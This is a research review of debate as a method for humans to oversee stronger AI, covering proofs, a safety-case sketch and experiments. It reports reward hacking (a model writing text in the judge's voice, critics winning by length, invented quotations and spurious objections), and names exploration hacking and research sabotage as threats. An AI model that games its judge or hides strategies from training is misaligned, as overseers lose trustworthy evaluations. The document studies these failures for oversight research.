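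The number of people the judge has to ask grows with *K*², so the rules save effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. The published constants are also so large that, even when *K* is 1, the judge would need about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem therefore shows how the effort grows with the length of an argument, but it isn't useful for planning a real debate.

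### Estimating instead of refuting

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Alice can again split a question into parts without writing everything out. Their first proof contained a mistake, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present the corrected theorem. The debate runs as follows:

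1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits the question into a few sub-questions.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the sub-questions. If these imply a different probability for the original question, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
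4. Alice chooses one sub-question, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that, for more points.
5. When they reach a question simple enough for a person, the judge answers it, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's last probability was from that answer.

Bob never has to find a flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say the claim is false and give each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a part and says 90 percent is too low. If they then learn the truth about that part, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so she gains nothing on average. She also gets no reward in step 1, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right.

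But Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and rests on a hundred parts, all true. Bob says the claim is false and gives each part a 99 percent chance of being true, as if one of them were false but he couldn't tell which. His probabilities are consistent with each other. Whichever part Alice picks, she can show only that he was off by one percentage point, although he was completely wrong about the claim.

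The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her arguments are *stable*. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a small probability ε of being changed. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. If a hundred parts all have to be true, ρ is 100. An argument with plenty of spare evidence has a much lower ρ. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so if Bob lies about a stable argument, he eventually loses more than he gained.

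Let *d* be the number of times the debaters split a question. If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answers to all its sub-questions, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points whatever Bob does. If she answers some questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to roughly that figure times the share she gets right. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's, as long as she splits each question into very few parts. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts, and this factor is about a billion for ten parts. The proof constructs the strategy by starting with even odds and correcting Bob's probabilities whenever a test based on Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry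 out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem therefore proves that a good enough strategy for Bob exists, but doesn't show that anyone can find it.

The rules also don't protect true claims that have only unstable arguments. In the 2020 example, the judge couldn't tell a sound proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime from an argument with a hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from the flawed argument, but Bob can also defeat the sound proof if every step of it has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could prove their mathematical claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate only claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

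### One check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules that work for the same kinds of argument. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that it is if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice has to say which papers are correct and support the assumption. Bob then picks one of those papers at random, and the debate continues about that paper alone.

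If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, but most don't, then at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 sub-answers must be false, so Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false one, slightly more than a quarter. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false sub-answer could make her conclusion wrong, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it.

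| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest false sub-answers if the claim is wrong | Chance that one check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. Each sub-answer gets a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, and any set of sub-answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. For the 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers get zero, so the sensitivity is 66/17.

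Bob also uses these weights to choose a sub-answer, picking *i* with probability *tᵢ* divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false sub-answers would reverse it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking a false one is therefore at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the rules' limit on sensitivity. Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds this limit.

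Whether a particular paper is correct may also be too hard for a person to judge, and then Alice has to split that question as well. Suppose there are three levels of splitting, with 99 sub-questions in each split and a sensitivity of at most 4. If Alice's original answer is wrong, the chance that Bob's random choices lead to a false answer that the judge can check is at least

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

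One debate would usually miss the lie. But an honest Alice never loses under these rules, so the designer can reject her answer if she loses even once. After *n* debates, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 − (63/64)*ⁿ*, which reaches 99 percent after 293 debates. The judge answers one simple question per debate, so 293 in total, compared with 99³ = 970,299 in the full tree.

The 2023 rules could reduce the judge's work further, to a single question, but the debaters would have to go through the whole tree. Under the new rules, Alice answers 99 sub-questions at each of three levels in every debate, or about 87,000 over all 293 debates.

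If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice can't win by counting papers, because that argument is too sensitive. She would also lose if she gave the opposite answer. She can win only by finding a less sensitive argument for her conclusion, so a loss doesn't mean that her answer was false. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them changed. That seems fair for literature reviews, though many true claims depend on a single fact.

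### Honest on average, or on every question

The equilibrium in prover-estimator debate is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, chooses the best reply. If the leader in rock-paper-scissors commits to rock, the follower can win with paper, but paper would lose if the leader switched to scissors. Similarly, the theorem gives Bob a good reply to any given strategy of Alice's, but he may need a new one whenever her strategy changes. Developers would therefore have to keep retraining Bob as Alice learns, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice.

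The guarantee is also an average over a whole collection of questions, so Alice can get a small share of them wrong. Suppose arguments have a ρ of 4, there are three levels, and the designer wants Alice to be right more than 95 percent of the time at equilibrium. The theorem then requires that Alice can answer every sub-question in all but about one in 25,600 cases, and it sets the same limit on unstable arguments. Even then, Alice's wrong answers could all be about the subject that matters most.

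In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. If Alice's answer is right and she has an argument with low enough sensitivity, she wins every debate. If her answer is wrong, Bob will almost certainly catch her if they debate the question enough times. This holds separately for each question, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues say that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable in practice, though their paper contains no training experiments.

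Bob's strategy is dominant partly because he has so little to do. He needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-answers, but not whether any of them are true. In the example, a short program that drew papers at random could replace him, which raises the question of whether debate needs a second debater.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. They prove that a judge can check a single AI system's work with few questions to the oracle if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. This condition is similar to low sensitivity. Their method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas in the debates of Li and colleagues, Alice can decide how to split each question as she goes.

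### A limit on all such rules

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better with sensitive arguments. They imagine a checker who sees the whole tree of sub-questions, gets help from an honest Bob, and can ask the oracle *m* questions. If the tree has *d* levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some of the oracle's answers can always be changed so that the correct conclusion is reversed, while the checker has at most an *m*/ρ*ᵈ* chance of asking about any of the changed answers. There are too many separate ways to reverse the conclusion for the checker to watch them all.

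A checker needs at least 0.98ρ*ᵈ* questions to be right 99 percent of the time, whether or not someone has made such a change. With three levels, that is 63 questions for a sensitivity of 4, and 122,500 if each conclusion in the tree rested on 50 of 99 papers. This is consistent with the 2023 result that the judge needs to ask only once, because the new figure also counts the predictions Bob has to make to find the false step.

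The proof assumes that the simple questions are all different and that any combination of answers is possible. But real people's answers are related. For example, a reader who learns that one paper from a laboratory is fraudulent will doubt the laboratory's other papers. Rules that used these patterns might avoid the limit. The methods for checking a single powerful computer avoid it by using the code of the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

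### The oracle's answers count as true

In these theorems, an answer to a hard question counts as correct if it follows from the oracle's answers to the simplest questions, whether or not those answers are true. If the oracle shares Kelvin's belief that the Earth's interior is rigid, a debater who says that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old counts as dishonest and should lose under the theorems, and better debate rules would only make this false verdict more reliable.

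The theorems extend human judgement from questions that people can answer to questions that they can't. This would be very useful if people were reliable on the simple questions, which the theorems assume. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether debate could work with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions.

Arguments with low sensitivity offer some protection against the oracle's mistakes. If 66 papers support a claim and the oracle wrongly rejects 16 of them, the remaining 50 are still a majority. But mistakes that share a cause can easily exceed that margin.

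Random mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose the judge unpredictably gets 1 percent of simple questions wrong. In 293 debates, an honest Alice would have a 95 percent chance of losing at least once, so the designer could no longer reject an answer after a single loss. The designer would have to compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose, which would take more debates. If the mistakes are predictable, Alice can avoid losing by predicting the judge's wrong answers and giving them herself.

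*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes an easier way to check what the oracle answered. Whoever answers the simple questions, such as a doctor or a laboratory, would digitally sign each answer. An AI system could then prove that its conclusion follows from genuine answers, without an opponent or any limit on sensitivity. But a signature only proves that the doctor made the diagnosis, not that the diagnosis is correct.

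### Does training reach the equilibrium?

A theorem about equilibrium is useful to developers only if training gets close to that equilibrium. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, and wrote before anyone had found the mistake in its proof. The developer would have to defend four claims:

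1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low while people use the system, because training continues.
4. With so few errors, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems mostly support the second claim, and only part of it. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process too large to run, in which debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and a judge considers every branch. A theorem could show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. The developer would also need evidence that the process mostly gives true answers, which depends on how good people are at judging the simplest questions. Alice could also exploit ambiguity by changing what a word means between sub-claims, because prover-estimator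 debate lacks the cross-examination that could stop her. Buhl and colleagues hope that future rules can combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim, which is about training, into three parts. A developer would first show that good strategies exist within realistic limits on computing power, which could be done with a theorem. The developer would then show that training has settled, meaning that further training brings little improvement. This is fairly easy to observe, but it shows only that the debaters have reached a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to their strategies don't help but a completely different strategy might still do much better.

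The evidence for the last part, that this local equilibrium is also global, is weak. Computers can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table of strategies and results, but debate is far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that ordinary training methods would avoid getting stuck at a poor local solution. Finding a good strategy may also be slow, because a model that has learned something from long experience might need a very large tree of arguments to justify it.

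Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. Training would then appear to have settled, and the developer might not notice that a better strategy existed. They admit that their focus on this danger is "mostly a hunch", and that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

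They suggest several tests. In one, developers stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The test would be less convincing if Bob were a copy of the same model, because he might be holding back too.

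## 2022 to 2026: what debating models do in experiments

If honesty is the best strategy in a debate, the judge should be right more often as debaters get better at winning. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They make the debaters more persuasive by using a stronger model, keeping the best of several speeches, or training on the judge's verdicts, then check whether the verdicts become more accurate.

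Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues back. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael described consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on people's ratings. In his version, the adviser has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

### Stories the judge hadn't read

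The early experiments used multiple-choice questions about short stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues gave people a time limit and arguments for and against the possible answers. Neither one round of arguments nor two made people significantly more accurate.

Debate did better when the judge couldn't see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who had read the story debated in front of judges who hadn't, and the judges did better than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and found that making them more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), a model trained by debating itself. Judges became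 more accurate as the model got better at winning, but training consultants to persuade did not improve verdicts.

The theory predicts these results, but the setting was favourable. The judge mainly lacked the text, and debaters could show quotations that the judge knew were genuine, so finding the right sentence could be enough to win. Much of the advantage disappears when the judge can read the story too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem but is worse than the debaters at solving it. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

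Michael and colleagues also warned that on some questions, both debaters might do best by making arguments too complex for the judge to follow. The debate would then reach a stalemate, even though both debaters knew the answer.

### Two results from one team

In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong. The judges were smaller models than the debaters: GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the proposed solutions without any arguments generally worked at least as well as debate or consultancy.

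Debate harmed the judge's accuracy most when both debaters were wrong. In these cases, on programming problems with two solutions from GPT-5-mini, the judge gave the right verdict 62 percent of the time after consultancy and 11 percent of the time after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

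They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating four versions of each speech and keeping the one with the highest reward. On the puzzles, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.6 to 80.1 percent when GPT-5-mini debated a single solution with a critic, but fell from 78.0 to 75.0 percent with consultancy. On the programming problems, the same selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate in two comparisons. The debaters already solved most of those problems, so they had less to argue about.

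By May the team had more encouraging results, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used mostly stronger models and a single format. A proposer writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, both speak in two rounds, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 harder ARC puzzles.

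The team scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60 percent of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 60 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
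|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The judges in February were also small models, which may be why debate did so badly then.

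Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, especially since both conditions held or failed together. The checking may also have contributed little. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge*, they found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of this drop, but the team suspects the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference.

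A commenter on the update said this was more a "scaffolded grader" than a debate, because the critic was free to agree. The team accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence that a second opinion from a better grader helps, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a critic is rewarded only for winning.

### Training against a judge that can't adapt

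Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

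They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- **Judge without debate.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- **Debate.** Bob, played by the same model, criticises Alice's solution within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
- **True answers.** A program compares Alice's final answer with the correct one.

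The third method gives a rough ceiling for the other two because it alone used the correct answers in training. The researchers used those answers only to measure progress in the other two.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge without debate | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain is modest and comes from three training runs without debate and four with it. Kenton and colleagues also warn that counting several attempts at the same problem as independent makes their results look more certain than they are.

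The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of Alice's solutions contained comments written in the voice of the judge or of Bob. The judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers about as well as before.

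Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the debaters had stopped improving by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice improved for roughly the first 40 percent of training and Bob for the first 25 percent. After that, neither improved consistently, and they didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. Training had more or less settled, at an accuracy below the ceiling. But the test used only opponents from nearby stages of training, so it couldn't show whether a very different strategy would have won.

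### When the critic wins by writing more

These results depended on the word limits. In early trials without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice was often right, so Bob must have won many debates he should have lost.

To see why training would settle there, suppose that Alice's chances of winning are as follows:

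| | Bob writes a short critique | Bob writes a long critique |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer is right | 80% | 5% |
| Alice's answer is wrong | 30% | 5% |

Bob does better with a long critique whether Alice is right or wrong, so he has no reason to go back to short ones. Once he always writes long critiques, Alice wins 5 percent of the time whatever she answers, so her reward no longer favors correct answers. As Kovařík and Carey's analysis would predict, this equilibrium depends on what the judge finds convincing, in this case length.

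With a word limit, the right-hand column no longer applies, and being right is an advantage again. But the limit also stops Bob from properly explaining subtle mistakes, and it doesn't prevent other tricks. With 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

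The rewards also overrode the instructions given to Bob and Alice. One version of Bob's prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to find the strongest evidence against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way with both. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He sometimes found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but at other times he quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since that was an easier way to win.

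Weakening the judge harmed the debaters' arguments more than their answers. Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, but her replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

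In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to assess her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether they were correct, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Irving and colleagues had hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. Bob's slow progress suggests that convincing this judge of the truth is hard, even for a debater who can recognise it.

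### Does the critic need training?

Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split between answers and arguments in a smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained a Qwen model on easier competition problems, with a much weaker model as judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the judge also rejected correct answers increasingly often, because the critic had learned to attack every solution with harsh, spurious objections. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

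The proposer could still improve because the judge was more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one, even if it rejected most of both. That may be enough for a developer who wants only the answers. But it would be a mistake to treat the verdicts in such a game as evidence about any particular answer.

A method that uses less compute imitates training without changing the model. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Choosing the solution that wins most often has an effect like training the proposer, and choosing the most damaging critique has an effect like training the critic, so the researchers could strengthen each side separately.

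On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the proposer's chance of winning but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference. A round of replies helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

This is a difficulty for the original argument for debate, which relies on each side pushing the other to improve. Yet when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't learn, the results were no better than with no critic, and they concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

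The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia's method picks the best solution to each problem separately, so it can't produce a trick that works on every problem, whereas training can. When Kenton and colleagues trained on fewer problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A fixed critic may therefore be enough until the proposer learns a trick that beats it on every problem. Arcadia also acknowledges that its samples were too small to detect a slight benefit from a better critic.

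Debate formats with better theoretical guarantees also need testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still called the result "Incentive Misalignment" in their subtitle. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies debates without a fixed structure, the kind that OpenAI's human judges could not reliably judge in 2019.

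### People as judges

Most of the judges in these later experiments were language models, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

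In the basic experiment, 41.3 percent of judges chose the correct statement before reading the debate and 57.6 percent did afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. So debate helped people correct their mistakes, but left them only moderately more accurate than random guessing. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave the correct answer 45.8 percent of the time before debate and 65.3 percent after it, which supports the suggestion by Irving and colleagues to use several judges.

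Language models didn't benefit as reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with debate.

Groups of seven model judges also discussed the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5 percent of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6 percent of the time. In groups of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since identical copies tend to share mistakes.

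These experiments tested the human judges more than the debaters. Nobody had trained the debaters to win in front of those judges, so the results don't show whether the judges would still improve if the debaters had that training.

### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can measure accuracy. Such questions also make a critic's job easier. A critic who says that a program fails can give an input that breaks it, which the judge can then try. A single test like this can rarely show whether a research plan is sensible, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder in such cases to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk.

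The judges also had some knowledge of the subject themselves. Flash Lite could solve two-thirds of the maths problems on its own, and Alice ended up only about 8 percentage points ahead. People overseeing a system far more capable than themselves might have no comparable knowledge to rely on.

Even supposedly checkable tasks needed a lot of repair. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 problems in the original programming set, and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the set raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Nobody could repair questions this way in subjects where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

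In one respect, mathematics may make debate look worse than it is, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, so even after Bob exposed a real mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem again. If the task were to produce sound reasoning, finding the mistake would be enough to reach a verdict.

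## Since 2023: whether a claim that survives all argument is therefore true

Without an answer key, researchers can't check whether the winner of a debate was right. They know only that its answer has survived the objections so far. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (2023), Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues asked when survival would be enough to conclude that an answer is true. They had trained a language model, DebateGPT, to debate itself, and had written a program called ArgRank to score the debates. ArgRank agreed with human verdicts on 54 percent of 35 test debates, which is close to chance. In the last chapter, they set such problems aside and ask what a perfectly engineered version of the system could discover with unlimited time and computing power.

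### Truth as the absence of a challenge

The ideal machine takes a position and searches for a coherent challenge to it, meaning a reason to reject it. It then searches for a challenge to the challenger, and so on. If the search ends because nothing is left to find, the last position has no coherent challenge. Bricman and colleagues propose that

P is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to P.

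They offer this as a procedure for finding truths and don't claim that it defines truth. Survival would be an infallible sign that a claim is true.

In their example, someone believes that her keys are on the ledge. The only possible challenge is a ledge with no keys on it, so she goes and looks. If the keys are there, she has ruled out the challenge and confirmed her belief at the same time. (Two people arguing about the keys in another room could not have done this.)

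The proposal combines two claims:

- **Claim A:** If there is no coherent challenge to P, then P is true.
- **Claim B:** If P is true, there is no coherent challenge to P.

Bricman and colleagues think nobody can dispute claim B, because anyone who objects to it offers a challenge and expects others to conclude from it that claim B is false. This argument works only if a "challenge" is an objection that nobody can ever answer. Kelvin's calculation was a coherent reason to reject the true claim that the Earth is billions of years old, and it stood for decades. If challenges must be unanswerable, claim B is true almost by definition. But claim A then implies that every falsehood has an unanswerable objection, which is a very strong claim.

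Bricman and colleagues also see that they can't establish claim A by looking for counterexamples and finding none. That would show only that claim A is unchallenged, and they would have to assume claim A to conclude from this that it is true.

### From challenges to sufficient reasons

They show how strong claim A is by deriving a famous principle from it:

1. Turn claim A around. If P is not true, there is a coherent challenge to P.
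2. Treat a challenge to P as a reason to accept "not P". If "not P" is true, there is then a reason to accept it.
3. Assume that the search was exhaustive and that this reason survived it. The reason is then sufficient.
4. Replace "not P" with Q. If Q is true, there is a sufficient reason to accept Q.

They identify the result with the *principle of sufficient reason*, the claim that everything has a reason, which Leibniz named in the late 17th century.

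Step 1 is valid in classical logic. Intuitionists would accept only that P can't be both untrue and free of challenges, for the same reason they reject the end of Fitch's proof.

Step 2 is less secure, because a reason to reject a claim need not be a reason to accept its opposite. John Perry showed that Kelvin's calculation gave no good reason to think the Earth was young, but he didn't show that it was old, since his own model fitted a wide range of ages. If objections like Perry's count as challenges, step 2 fails. If they don't, claim A requires positive evidence against every falsehood.

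Step 3 uses claim A again, by treating a reason as good enough if nobody can challenge it. This is legitimate because the purpose is to find out what claim A implies. Step 4 is harmless in classical logic, where every claim is equivalent to the negation of another.

The bigger problem is the result's name. Leibniz's principle is about why things are as they are, while step 4 is about reasons to *believe* they are so. The lead in old ores gives us a reason to believe that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old, but it doesn't explain why the Earth formed then.

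A fact can have one kind of reason, an explanation or evidence, without the other. If a uranium atom decays at random, there may be no explanation of why it decayed at that moment, but a detector can give excellent evidence that it did. Churchill's sneezes presumably had causes, but no evidence of the sneezes is left.

Much of the support that Bricman and colleagues offer is for the claim that facts have explanations. They cite five psychological studies by Partington, Vesga and Nichols, in which people consistently judged that facts must have an explanation, even one that nobody can know. These studies show what people expect, which may not be how the world is, and a debater can't use an explanation that nobody can know. Bricman and colleagues also cite an argument about explanations by the philosopher Michael Della Rocca. He argues that anyone who thinks some facts have explanations and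 others don't should be able to explain where the line falls, and that so far nobody has.

Bricman and colleagues also point out that a critic who shows a claim is true has given a reason to accept it, so the claim can't be an example of a truth without a reason. But Fitch's example of the uncounted books doesn't require showing which claim is true. Either "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is true, or the same statement with "odd" is. Fitch's proof shows that nobody could know the true one. Nobody could therefore have a sufficient reason to accept it. So if a reason has to be one that somebody could have, there is a truth without a sufficient reason.

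### What the authors concede

Bricman and colleagues accept that their defence is circular. At best they have shown that nobody is in a position to challenge the principle of sufficient reason, and they would need claim A to infer that the principle is true.

They also accept that a debate might never end. The decisive challenge could be somewhere in an endless space of arguments, or the debaters might keep clarifying their words without ever removing all ambiguity. Someone watching the machine would know only that the current position had survived so far.

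Their third concession is that a perfect debater could invent a whole universe in which a false claim is true, because unlike a human liar it would have no trouble keeping a growing story consistent. Bricman and colleagues conclude that debaters arguing about physical facts need access to the relevant parts of the real world. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) offers a partial remedy for a program that looks for the most coherent set of claims. It suggests forcing the program to accept conclusively established facts, so that the result also has to fit reality. This would exclude many invented worlds, but somebody has to decide which facts are established and could get it wrong, as a physicist in 1880 might have done by including the rigidity of the Earth.

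Ordinary mistakes can also make survival misleading. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) models a debate as a process of elimination. With three propositions, each true or false, there are eight possible positions. The argument "p, therefore q" eliminates every position on which p is true and q is false. Valid arguments never eliminate the true position. But the debaters may run out of arguments that their strategies allow while several positions remain, so false positions survive along with the true one.

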